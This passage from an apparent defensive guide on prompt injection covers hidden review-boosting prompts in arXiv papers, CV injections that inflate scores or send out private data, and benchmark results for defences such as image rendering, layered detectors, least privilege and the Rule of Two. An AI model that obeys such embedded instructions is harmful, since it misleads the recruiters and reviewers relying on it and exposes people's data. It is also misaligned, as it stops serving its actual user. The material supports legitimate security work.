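The best-documented case of hidden text in uploads comes from academic publishing. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI systems in papers on arXiv, a site where scientists post work before publication. The instructions were meant for any language model a reviewer might use to assess the paper. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for the same phrases and found 18 such papers. Ten asked for a positive review, three told the model to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The other three outlined a whole review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention.

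The count of 18 papers is a lower bound, because authors gain most from a hidden instruction in the copy they submit to a conference, which the public never sees, and they can delete it before they post the paper. Lin found no hidden instructions on four other sites for unpublished papers. Many of the 18 used nearly identical wording, which suggests that authors copied it from one another.

Some authors admitted that the practice was inappropriate. Others defended it as a trap for lazy reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin answers that a real trap would contain a neutral instruction that doesn't benefit the author. Murray found one paper that fits this description, with hidden text asking any AI reviewer to include an innocuous phrase and otherwise leave the review unchanged. ICML's organisers made the same distinction in a 2025 statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. They classed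 a hidden request for a favourable review as misconduct, even though ICML forbade its reviewers to use language models. They compared it to offering a bribe to someone who isn't allowed to take one.

Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, generated about 1,000 reviews with a range of models and found that very simple hidden prompts could raise the acceptance rate to 100%. But many of the models recommended accepting more than 95% of papers without a hidden prompt, so the injection could do little to raise their acceptance rates. In a brief test by Lin, hidden prompts had no effect when the user explicitly asked the model for criticism.

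Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*. They had 12 models review each of 898 papers from two AI conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, with and without a hidden instruction to be positive. A doctored font made the instruction look like a copyright notice. To allow for the models' generosity, they counted only papers that the model had originally scored below 8 out of 10. The table shows the share of these that rose to 8 or more for five of the models.

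| Model | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.1% | 91.9% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.4% | 69.4% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.2% | 47.4% | 25.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 4.9% | 0.4% |

The same line of hidden text therefore greatly changed one model's reviews and barely affected another's. The percentages for Gemini cover few papers, because it had already given most of them 8 or more, and it scored only 13% of the ICLR 2025 papers below 8. Moving the instruction to the end of the paper made it more effective on Gemini, while repeating it made no consistent difference. Li and colleagues didn't test any defences. PhantomLint's comparison ought to expose the font trick, since OCR would read a copyright notice where the file has an instruction, but Murray tested only a font that shows characters as blanks.

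All of these experiments measured reviews that a model wrote by itself, and none shows that any of the 18 papers received a better review or was accepted because of its hidden text. The clearest evidence that hidden text reaches real reviews comes from conference organisers. For its 2026 conference, ICML placed hidden instructions in every submitted PDF that would subtly influence the wording of a review if the reviewer gave the file to a language model. *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, an article on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, reported that this identified hundreds of reviewers who had used AI against the rules, and that ICML rejected just under 500 papers over violations of its policy. The hidden instructions therefore changed the wording of hundreds of reviews that people submitted under their own names, but no one has shown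 that they changed the verdicts.

ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) says the measure is easy to get around and may catch only careless reviewers who paste a model's output straight into the form. A gate that removes hidden text would defeat it completely. The episode also shows that hidden text in a file doesn't prove that the file's author put it there. One researcher told The Transmitter that she had found a hidden prompt in the copy of her paper that the NeurIPS organisers prepared for reviewers. A recruitment agency could alter a candidate's CV in the same way, so an operator should be cautious about automatically rejecting candidates whose CVs contain hidden text.

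Authors can influence a model's review without hiding anything. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes experiments in which rewording an abstract, without changing its meaning, raised the scores models gave. The new wording contains no instruction, so it isn't prompt injection. A gate couldn't remove it, because the file contains only the candidate's or author's own account of their work.

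### Turning text into a picture

Developers can weaken an instruction that the gate can't remove by changing how the model receives it. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) proposes drawing all untrusted text as an image. The recruiter's request and the developer's instructions still arrive as text, but the CV arrives as a picture of black words on a white page. The software doesn't filter or rewrite any of the text. The method requires no training, so it works with a rented model that accepts images.

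Showing a model an uploaded document as an image may make it safer to read. Images can carry injections well, but Zhang and colleagues argue that the same words influence a model even more as text. Developers teach models to follow instructions mostly with written examples, whereas images usually appear in training as something to describe or answer questions about. To test this, the team gave six models two conflicting instructions, such as to reply with "hello" and to reply with "goodbye", one as text and the other in an image. Each model almost always followed an instruction given alone, whether as text or in an image. When given both, the models followed the text from two times (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 300 times (Kimi-K2.6) as often as the image.

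The team tested the defence, which they call Pictionary, on ten models using two benchmarks, DirectInject and AgentDojo. Despite its name, DirectInject tests indirect injections in uploaded documents (an article, code, a CV and an email). AgentDojo uses simulated tasks. Against seven fixed attacks, rendering never increased the attack success rate. On DirectInject, it reduced the rate from 75% to zero for GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 100% to 64.3% for Grok 4.3.

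Zhang and colleagues then used adaptive attacks, which had defeated most of the text guardrails that Nasr and colleagues tested. One program used reinforcement learning to find short additions to an injection, and another used a language model to write and revise whole injections. Seven professional testers spent 144 hours on the task, at a cost of about $20,000, and submitted 2,894 strategies. Both the programs and the testers could attack the rendered version directly. The researchers pooled the successful attacks, tried them all on six models, and counted a case as lost if any attack worked. The results below are for AgentDojo's banking tasks.

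| Model | Text | Rendered as an image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |

The large drops for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini are the best result against adaptive attacks of any training-free guardrail covered so far. On DirectInject, which is closer to the recruiter's situation, the success rate of the pooled automated attacks fell from 98.2% to 10.7% for Haiku and from 100% to 17.8% for GPT-5.4 mini.

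In the other rows, the apparent improvements for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite each amount to a single case out of at most 45 banking cases. GPT-5.5 and Opus resisted most attacks even without rendering, while nearly all of them still succeeded against Gemini with it. Haiku's high rate of successful attacks without rendering is also partly a result of the experiment's design. The researchers told Haiku to act without asking for clarification, because no attack succeeded in the reported trials with its normal instructions.

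Rendering has a drawback for CVs that contain hidden text. Pictionary draws text extracted from the file, so a line of white text that the recruiter couldn't see becomes clear black text in the model's image. An operator could avoid this by first comparing the extracted text with the visible page, or by giving the model an image of the page as a person would see it.

The defence also worked when Zhang and colleagues converted untrusted text into speech for two models that accept audio. Attack success fell from 27.3% to 1.3% on one model and from 50.5% to 15.8% on the other. They present this as evidence that the change of medium matters, and don't recommend speech for real products.

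### What rendering costs

Rendering a document as an image does little harm to a model's performance when the model only needs the general meaning. On τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, three models completed 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points fewer tasks when every tool result arrived as an image. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix bugs in real software, Kimi-K2.6 still solved 65% of the tasks, but GPT-5.4 mini fell from 66% to 56% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 66% to 57%.

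Programming suffers more because an editing tool needs an exact copy of the line it will change, and one misread character makes the edit fail. With rendering, the share of Haiku's edits that failed in this way rose from 0.8% to 37.4%, though the model could often try again. A CV also contains strings that must be copied exactly. When the researchers had models copy out rendered pages, Haiku correctly copied 92.7% of the items containing a digit, an @ sign or a web link, compared with 100% from text. Many of the errors were in long runs of digits, while email addresses were nearly always correct. A recruiter's software should therefore take phone numbers and dates from the original file, not from the model's reading of an image.

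Images also cost more to process. Zhang and colleagues found that the cost of a task rose by 26% to 55% across the six combinations of model and benchmark they priced. Long documents need to be split into several pages, because software shrinks a single tall image until the model can't read it.

### Which commands still work in a picture

An average success rate can hide large differences between kinds of command. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed up the work on rendering by asking six models questions about 191 documents, each presented as text and as an image. An injected command told the model to add a marker after its answer, put the answer in a particular format, or replace the answer with a fixed phrase. The model's standing instructions said the document was untrusted. The table gives attack success rates for text and then for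 images.

| Model | Add a marker | Change the format | Replace the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8% → 5.0% | 71.7% → 11.4% | 98.7% → 78.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.0% → 0% | 72.1% → 0% | 29.5% → 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.5% → 0% | 5.1% → 0% | 0.9% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.0% → 47.3% | 97.9% → 59.8% | 30.6% → 0.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.1% → 4.5% | 61.6% → 1.9% | 0.2% → 0% |
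| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.9% → 0.6% | 89.3% → 6.7% | 3.6% → 0% |

Rendering helped in every case, but Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that anyone can download, still obeyed 77.96% of the commands to replace its answer. A dishonest candidate would want this kind of command because it could turn a poor assessment into a recommendation. An operator who tested Qwen only with the command to add a marker would have concluded that rendering had almost solved the problem.

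Larger type and higher image resolution also each raised the rate at which Qwen followed replacement commands by more than 25 percentage points. Lowering the resolution gave better protection but made Qwen's answers to ordinary questions less accurate, which limits how far an operator can reduce it.

Protection shrank further when the attacker could try several wordings. Liu and colleagues wrote 16 versions of each command, ranked them on 30 documents, and tried the best ones in order on another 60. In this test the command had a page to itself. With one attempt, the command to add a marker succeeded on Qwen 37 percentage points less often in images than in text. After eight attempts the difference was about 3 points, and the command to change the format succeeded every time in both images and text. Gemini's protection against those two commands faded similarly, although it still resisted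 the replacement command better in images. For GPT-5-nano, images remained clearly safer throughout. The searches in *The Attacker Moves Second* were much more extensive than eight attempts from a prepared list.

Some models did worse at ordinary tasks when they had to combine evidence. On the documents' original questions, all six models scored between 93% and 102% of their scores with text. Liu and colleagues then added questions whose answers depended on two separate passages. A recruiter asks this kind of question when checking whether a candidate's dates of employment overlap. On the added questions, Qwen's score fell to 62% of its text result and GPT-5-nano's to 89%, while the scores of Haiku, Gemini and GLM did not fall.

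### Reading a command without obeying it

Models can read some rendered commands that they don't obey, so illegibility probably doesn't fully explain why rendering works. When asked to copy out the injected passage, Gemini did so correctly for more than 90% of the rendered commands to add a marker or change the format. When answering a question, it obeyed only 38% of the marker commands and 58% of the format commands. GPT-5-nano copied out more than half of the commands and obeyed none.

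Liu and colleagues also ran OCR on the rendered pages and gave Qwen the resulting text, which removed much of the protection. Qwen followed 41.8% of the commands in this text, which contained OCR errors, compared with 1.1% in the images and 71% in the original text.

Rendering a document doesn't solve the problem of open-ended requests, because a model can readily obey a rendered command if the user's request allows it. When the user permitted any operation specified in the document, Gemini obeyed every command, in images as well as text.

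Experiments on Qwen's internals suggest that the model stores commands in text differently from commands in images. Liu and colleagues blocked the model from using the input positions that held a command to add a marker. The command's success rate fell from 91% to zero in text but only from 53% to 47% in images, where it reached zero only when the researchers blocked the whole page. The image encoder mixes information from across a page before the language part of the model receives it, so traces of the command end up in other positions. A defence that removes suspicious lines from an image therefore has to do so before the encoder processes it.

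### Why the protection may not last

Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect of rendering to how developers currently train their models, which developers can change. They drew 12,379 harmless instructions as images and trained three downloadable models to follow them. The training included no attacks, but it raised the success rate of injections in images by 13 to 19 percentage points, because the models had learned that an image can contain instructions to follow.

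They also compared models before and after their developers had trained them to follow instructions. For Qwen3.5-9B, this training was associated with a rise in attack success from 2.4% to 69% for text, but only from zero to 4.8% for images. Before this training, one larger model already had attack success rates of 50% for text and 2.4% for images, so instruction training can't be the whole cause of the gap. The harmless-image experiment also lacked a comparison group trained on the same instructions as text, so it can't rule out that the training made models more obedient in general. Still, the result gives operators a reason to worry about product updates, because developers increasingly want models that can work from screenshots, and training them to do so could unintentionally weaken the defence.

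Rendering a document as an image does not protect against an injection that is already in an image, such as a scanned CV, a screenshot or a photograph of a letter. Chen and colleagues showed how successful a persistent attacker can be with such images. The gate can still use OCR to screen the text in a scan, but it is less clear whether the model should also see the transcript. Qwen's response to OCR text suggests that a model can follow a command in a transcript that it would have ignored in the image. However, Chen and colleagues found that adding a transcript, with warnings before and after it, made attacks less successful on the three commercial models they tested. Until someone tests both findings on the same model, the more cautious choice is to use the transcript for screening and keep it out of the model's input.

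## How much protection do several layers give together?

An operator can layer guardrails so that an injection has to get past all of them. The combination is usually stronger than its best single layer, but often much weaker than the layers' separate results suggest. This is because one well-disguised injection can get past several layers for the same reason. Few tests have measured all the layers together, and the low attack success rates that developers publish depend heavily on how they ran the tests.

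### A stack for the recruiter's assistant

Suppose a recruiter uploads a CV and asks the assistant to score it. An operator could arrange six layers in this order:

| Layer | What it works on | What it contributes that the others don't |
|---|---|---|
| Upload gate | The original file | Finds text that is in the file but not visible on the page |
| Input detector | The extracted text | Finds wording that resembles known injections before the model reads it |
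| Marking or rendering | The same text, on its way to the model | Shows the model which words came from the CV |
| Model | The developer's instructions, the request and the CV together | Can judge whether a passage makes sense in a CV |
| Tool-call check | The proposed action and the recruiter's request | Finds an action the recruiter didn't ask for, however the CV worded it |
| Output check | The finished reply | Finds a web link or a known secret before it leaves the system |

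The order matters, because the gate has to catch hidden text before rendering makes it clearly legible to the model.

The number of layers that protect the recruiter depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose the visible text of a CV describes a verification step that requires emailing the candidate's details to an outside address. The gate finds nothing hidden, and the detector may classify the text as ordinary business writing. If the model then tries to send the email, the tool-call check can still block it, because the recruiter asked only for a score.

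A visible line asking screening software to rate the applicant highly effectively faces about two layers of protection rather than six. The attack needs no tool call, and the manipulated score contains no link or secret, so the last two layers can't stop it. The detector might catch the line. If it doesn't, the outcome depends on the model, which marking or rendering may help.

### Why miss rates rarely multiply

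Suppose three layers each miss 10% of injections. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. Independence means that an injection which has passed the first layer is no more likely than any other to pass the second. Without it, the correct calculation is

P(all three miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first did) × P(third misses, given that both did)

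and the last two terms can be far above 10%.

Suppose there are 1,000 injections, of which 900 are crude and 100 look like ordinary business text. Each layer alone misses 18 of the crude ones (2%) and 82 of the disguised ones (82%), or 10% overall. Even if the layers' misses are independent within each group, about 55 of the disguised injections get past all three layers (100 × 0.82³), along with practically none of the crude ones. The three layers together therefore miss 5.5%, which is 55 times the 0.1% you would get by multiplying their overall miss rates (0.1³). If every layer missed all of the disguised injections and none of the crude ones, three layers would miss the same 10% as one.

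Layers are more likely to fail on different injections if they use different information. Two classifiers that read the same CV will probably share weaknesses, whereas a tool-call check also uses the recruiter's request. Tests by Ma and colleagues suggest this, because open-ended tasks weakened PIGuard much more than the defences that held the agent to a plan. But the team tested these defences one at a time, so the results don't show how many attacks would have passed a combination. An operator has to run the same injections through all the layers together and count those that succeed to find that out.

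### Repeated attempts

An attack that succeeds 1% of the time sounds unlikely to matter. Over 100 independent attempts, however, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Real attack attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported a test by the security company Gray Swan in which strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with 100.

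The likely reason is that targets differ. An average success rate of 1% could mean that an attack always works in one scenario out of 100 and never in the rest, in which case repeating it gains nothing. However, an attacker who studies the replies can make later attempts better than the first. When Deep and colleagues tested security rules at both ends of a chatbot's prompt, 0.4% of attacks leaked something in a 25-round test and 3.8% did in a 277-round test. The independence formula is therefore only a rough guide, and a success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

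### Two measurements of added layers

The same researchers ran one of the few tests of a complete stack against an adaptive attacker. With every measure except the output filter, the worst leak scored only 0.10, too little to include an exact copy of a secret. Each measure that relied on the model eventually let almost everything leak when used alone. The combination was clearly better than its parts, but this was a single run against one model, and the result may not hold for uploaded documents.

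Added safeguards lowered the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through its graphical interface, but a persistent attacker still succeeded more often than not. According to Anthropic figures reported by VentureBeat, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without the safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

### INFUSE

An assistant reads text from many places, and a guardrail built for one may not work in another. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that run commands in a computer terminal, with injections hidden in file names, file contents, settings files, command output, and archives (files that bundle other files). This matters for uploads too, because a detector that receives only the body of a CV never checks the text in its file name.

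The benchmark has 40 tasks, such as fixing software or organising files, and 56 attacks with aims that include stealing data and gaining extra privileges. A language model that judged the records found that attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average across 19 models without added defences. A stricter check for concrete evidence, such as a changed password file, gave 15.4%. More capable models weren't reliably safer. GPT-5 followed injections in 26.3% of runs, often treating them as a necessary step in the user's task. It still completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user who checked only the finished work might have noticed nothing wrong.

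The judge probably missed some successful attacks. In one sample, human reviewers thought the agent had complied in 60 cases, and the judge missed 24 of them, though the researchers had deliberately included many hard-to-judge cases.

They then compared five defences on 20 attacks and up to ten of the most vulnerable tasks, using five models:

| Defence | What it does | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
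| None | Nothing | 58.2% |
| Instructional hardening | Puts the user's task in brackets and repeats after each result that only this task counts | 14.3% |
| Delimiters | Labels each result with its source and tells the model not to obey untrusted data | 25.7% |
| Paraphrasing | Has a model rewrite each result as neutral information | 41.9% |
| Qwen Guard | Has a separate model block suspicious results | 43.8% |
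| Llama Guard | Does the same with a different guard model | 44.0% |

The two guard models were designed to screen chat for unsafe content, and much of that protection didn't extend to injections in files and command output. Nguyen and colleagues asked the models specifically about attempts to override instructions, but another prompt or a purpose-built detector might do better. The researchers don't break down the defence results by where the injection appeared, so we can't tell from the comparison whether a defence that works on file contents also works on file names.

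Limits on what the agent may do also failed to carry over to a new setting. Progent, which sets such limits, had held attack success to 7.7% in tests by Ma and colleagues, where the agent chose from a fixed set of tools. Nguyen and colleagues adapted it to terminal commands, which are much more varied, and found no measurable benefit on any of five models. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, attack success rose from 6.5% to 27.1%. The adapted version also cut task completion by roughly two thirds or more on three of the four models with completion data. These results don't show that the original fails with the tools it was designed for.

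Training held up better. Meta SecAlign reduced attack success from 29.6% to 7.8% on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

Instructional hardening did best of the five defences, but the attacks were written in advance and didn't adapt to it. Similar prompt-based rules failed against the longer attacks by Deep and colleagues. The comparison is also uneven, because most models were tested with the first three defences on only seven of the ten tasks. *INFUSE* tests many defences, but each one separately, so it can't show how much a second layer adds to the first.

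### What developers publish

Developers also test their own models, and Anthropic publishes unusually detailed results in its system cards, the documents that accompany its models. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the company's July 2026 results, which also cover models from Meta and OpenAI. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* attributes the benchmark used for those results to Gray Swan and gives a separate figure for browser agents. The consultancy Digital Applied (2026) reports a coding result for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 describes the attackers in its coding and computer-use tests as adaptive.

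In the table, a dash means that the quoted figure came without that detail.

| Model and test | Attempts | Attack success | Adaptive attacks | Added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% | Yes | Off |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% | Yes | Off |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% | Yes | Off |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | 57.1% | Yes | On |
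| Claude Fable 5, coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Yes | — |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.2% | — | — |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% | — | — |
| Claude Opus 5, browser, 129 scenarios | — | 0% | — | — |
| Meta Muse Spark, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 16.5% | — | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 20.0% | — | — |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card, but adds a reservation about malicious instructions. The company has since released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, announced in November, so none of the rates in the table describes its latest models.

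An operator who relied on Opus 4.6's zero attack success rate in coding would badly underestimate the risk when the same model clicks through web pages. No attacks succeeded against Opus 5's browser agent in 129 scenarios, which is encouraging, but even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

Fable 5's headline figure of 0.41% could be the share of individual attempts that succeeded or the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded. In the first case, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts on one scenario would have about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. In the second, the model resisted every attempt in nearly all scenarios.

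Rates from different developers can't be ranked against each other because the tests may differ in the attackers' skill, the number of tries, the tools available and the safeguards in place. The software around the model also affects the rate. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded in their own simple agent and repeated them with the same models in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 22.4% worked again.

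Results on a shared benchmark, such as the ones for Opus 5, Muse Spark and GPT-5.6 Sol, allow a fairer comparison. They still don't show which company's product is safest, because a product may include safeguards that a test of the model leaves out. A developer can also choose which results to emphasise. Anthropic's summary for Mythos 5 highlighted the best result any model had achieved on Gray Swan's benchmark at the time. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* pointed to other results in the same card, which the analysts read as showing that the model and its safeguards had become worse at blocking injections. Both can be accurate if they rest on different tests.

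The published figures for OpenAI's and Google's models, above and in The Decoder's reports, come from comparisons in which Anthropic's model did best. In the Opus 4.5 comparison, attack success rates for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro reached 92%. Those models are now old, and a rate for the Gemini model would not describe Google's products with their own protections switched on.

### What stacking costs

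Each layer adds false alarms as well as protection. If three detectors each wrongly flag 1% of harmless uploads, and the software blocks a file when any of them flags it, the combined rate is

1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3%

or about 29,700 honest uploads in every million, compared with 10,000 for one detector. This again assumes independence. If the detectors flag the same harmless files, the total stays near 1%, but detectors that agree so closely probably miss many of the same injections too.

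An operator could instead block a file only when two of the three detectors flag it. With independent errors, false alarms would fall to about 300 per million. But if each detector misses 10% of injections, the combined miss rate would rise from 0.1% to 2.8%.

A commercial example shows how much tuning can matter, although it involves safeguards against misuse in areas such as cybersecurity, not injection detectors. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said that its cautious settings would sometimes catch harmless requests and that the safeguards were triggered in under 5% of sessions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the protection is equally robust. If so, many of the earlier blocks inconvenienced users without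 making anyone safer. When Fable blocks a request, an older model answers it instead, which makes a false alarm less disruptive than a refusal.

Extra layers also take time and money. Rendering adds 26% to 55% to the cost of a task, and MELON adds a second run. An operator who combined them might pay about 2.5 to 3.1 times as much as for a single run on plain text, if both runs cost the same. Some checks on an upload can run at the same time, so the recruiter waits only for the slowest, but a tool-call check has to wait until the model proposes an action.

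Layers can also make the assistant worse at its job. In *INFUSE*, instructional hardening lowered Gemma-3-12B's task completion rate by 16.9 percentage points but raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's by 42.4 points.

### Slowing the attacker down

The best argument for layers is that they force an attacker to experiment, and failed experiments can raise alarms. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding unnoticed and a 50% chance of raising an alarm. If the operator cuts the attacker off at the first alarm, the chance of success before then is

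0.01 / (0.01 + 0.50) ≈ 2%

compared with 63% for an attacker who can make 100 attempts undisturbed. Even a detector that misses half of the attempts can therefore be valuable if someone acts on its alarms.

False alarms also accumulate for honest users. A recruitment agency that uploads 100 harmless CVs to a system with a 1% false-positive rate has a 63% chance of triggering at least one alarm. Suspending accounts at the first alarm would soon lock out many of the operator's best customers. Repeated alarms on slightly different versions of one document are better evidence that someone is probing the system.

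Attackers can avoid this kind of monitoring by opening new accounts, or by practising on their own copy of the assistant and submitting only the attack that works. EchoLeak got past three barriers with one email. The barriers didn't share a flaw, but the researchers could look for a way around each in turn.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes even a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The operator of the recruiter's assistant should therefore assume that some injection will eventually get through every layer, and decide which files the assistant can read and which actions it can take with that in mind.

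## What limits the damage when an injection gets through?

An operator can limit the damage by restricting in advance what the assistant can do while untrusted text is in its input. If an assistant that has just opened a CV can't send email, no wording in the CV will make it send one. Ordinary software can enforce these limits, so they hold even when the model follows the injection. However, they make the assistant less useful, and they don't stop a CV from misleading the model about the candidate.

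### Fewer privileges after opening a CV

David C recommends giving a model that processes someone's text no more privileges than that person has, a principle that came out of an exchange on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. It is a strict form of least privilege, the older security rule that a program should have only the access its task requires. A stranger who emails a company can't use its internal tools, so a model reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to use them either.

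A job candidate can send the recruiter a CV and perhaps check the progress of their own application. Once the recruiter's assistant opens a CV, it should therefore lose these tools:

| Tool the assistant loses | What an injected CV could otherwise do with it |
|---|---|
| Searching other applicants' files | Copy their personal details into the reply |
| Reading the recruiter's mailbox and calendar | Obtain confidential correspondence |
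| Sending email | Pass private details to an outsider, or write to colleagues in the recruiter's name |
| Booking interviews | Put the candidate in the diary |
| Editing applicant records | Reject a rival or change a stored score |
| Opening web addresses | Carry data out of the company inside an address |
| Saving notes for later conversations | Influence the assistant's future answers |

The assistant can still read the CV and give the recruiter a score. Scoring goes beyond the strict principle, because candidates can't set their own scores. The operator has to make this exception for the assistant to be useful, but it leaves the score open to manipulation. Candidates also have no right to read each other's CVs, so the assistant should open each CV in a separate session.

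The software has to take the tools away, since an instruction not to use them would again rely on the model to comply. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, advises issuing short-lived credentials for a particular task and checking permission at the system the action would affect. The calendar service would then reject a credential issued for scoring a CV, whatever request the model sent.

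To book an interview, the recruiter can start a new session and type the candidate's name. But if they paste the assistant's summary of the CV into it, they bring in untrusted text, and the privileges should drop again.

The principle is simple, but following it limits what an agent can do. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* reports that David C took a solution from social media, apparently this one, whose author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Agents are appealing in large part because they can read a stranger's message and then act on it with the user's own access.

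### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a looser limit. Meta lists three properties an agent can have:

- It processes untrusted inputs.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

Meta argues that until someone can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties within one session. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for instance with a person approving its actions.

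An assistant that scores CVs already has the first two properties, because CVs are both untrusted and private. It therefore must not be able to send email or change records. A separate assistant could have the second and third properties, booking interviews from the recruiter's typed instructions without reading any CVs. Another could have the first and third, visiting candidates' websites in a browser that holds no company data or saved logins.

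An agent can also change its combination partway through a session. In Meta's example, an agent starts with access to the internet and then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it accesses internal systems. It may have picked up an injection by then, but it can no longer send anything out.

Willison's account of data theft through private data, untrusted text and an outside channel partly inspired the rule, but he objected to one of the pairs it permits. *New prompt injection papers* points out that Meta's diagram marked untrusted inputs combined with the power to change things as "safe". An agent with both can do harm without any private data. For example, a CV containing injected instructions could make such an assistant send fraudulent messages from the company's own address.

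Willison's objection is right, and it matters most for operators who treat the Rule of Two as a complete test. Meta presents the rule as a way to avoid the most serious consequences of an injection, and acknowledges that it doesn't prevent lesser ones such as misinformation in the agent's reply. An inflated CV score is misinformation of this kind, so an assistant can satisfy the rule and still recommend the wrong candidate.

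### Six patterns for building an agent

The Rule of Two limits an agent's access but doesn't describe how to build the agent. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) set out six designs meant to stop untrusted text from triggering harmful actions once an agent has read it. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so each design gives up some flexibility.

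| Pattern | What it forbids | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and can't see their results | Nothing through the results, though a user's own message can still steer the choice |
| Plan-then-execute | Material read during the task can't add steps to the plan | Change what goes into a planned step, such as the text of an email |
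| Map-reduce | A model that reads one document can't see the others or use harmful tools, and can return only a restricted result | Misreport its own document |
| Dual LLM | The model with tools can't read untrusted text, and the model that reads it has no tools | Falsify the values that the second model extracts |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program before any untrusted data arrives, and that data can't rewrite it | Falsify values or text that pass through the program |
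| Context-minimisation | The user's message is no longer in the input when the model writes its final answer | Distort the database query or other request made before the message was removed |

A fixed plan gives little protection when its tools are powerful. In one of the paper's case studies, an assistant that organises a user's files plans to use only commands that find and move files. An injection could still make it find sensitive documents and move them to a public network drive.

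The map-reduce pattern is usually the best fit for processing documents. In a case study on CV screening, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues have a separate model read each CV and fill in fields such as years of experience, industry experience and highest degree. Ordinary software can then rank the candidates from those fields. If a CV contains an instruction to ignore everyone who worked for a certain company, the other candidates are unaffected because the model reading that CV is never given theirs. The injection can still exaggerate its own candidate's experience, but a candidate could also do that by lying on an ordinary CV.

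A simpler design in the same case study has software retrieve the CVs most similar to the job requirements, without a model reading them in full. This resists injections, but it can rank candidates only by similarity. If a model then summarises the top few CVs, it is again exposed to injections, and an attacker can get a CV into that group by tailoring it to the public job advertisement.

The dual LLM pattern can produce safer summaries of CVs. A model that never reads the CVs writes a template, such as a sentence comparing two candidates' years of experience, and other models extract the numbers to fill it. This prevents an injection in a CV from rewriting the summary, but the recruiter gets only the comparisons in the template.

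### Fixed output formats

Map-reduce depends on restricting what the reading model can return. Software can enforce a format by letting the model generate only tokens that fit it, or by checking the finished answer and asking again if it doesn't fit. A score from 0 to 100 has 101 possible values, so a CV can't pass a sentence of instructions through it to the next model.

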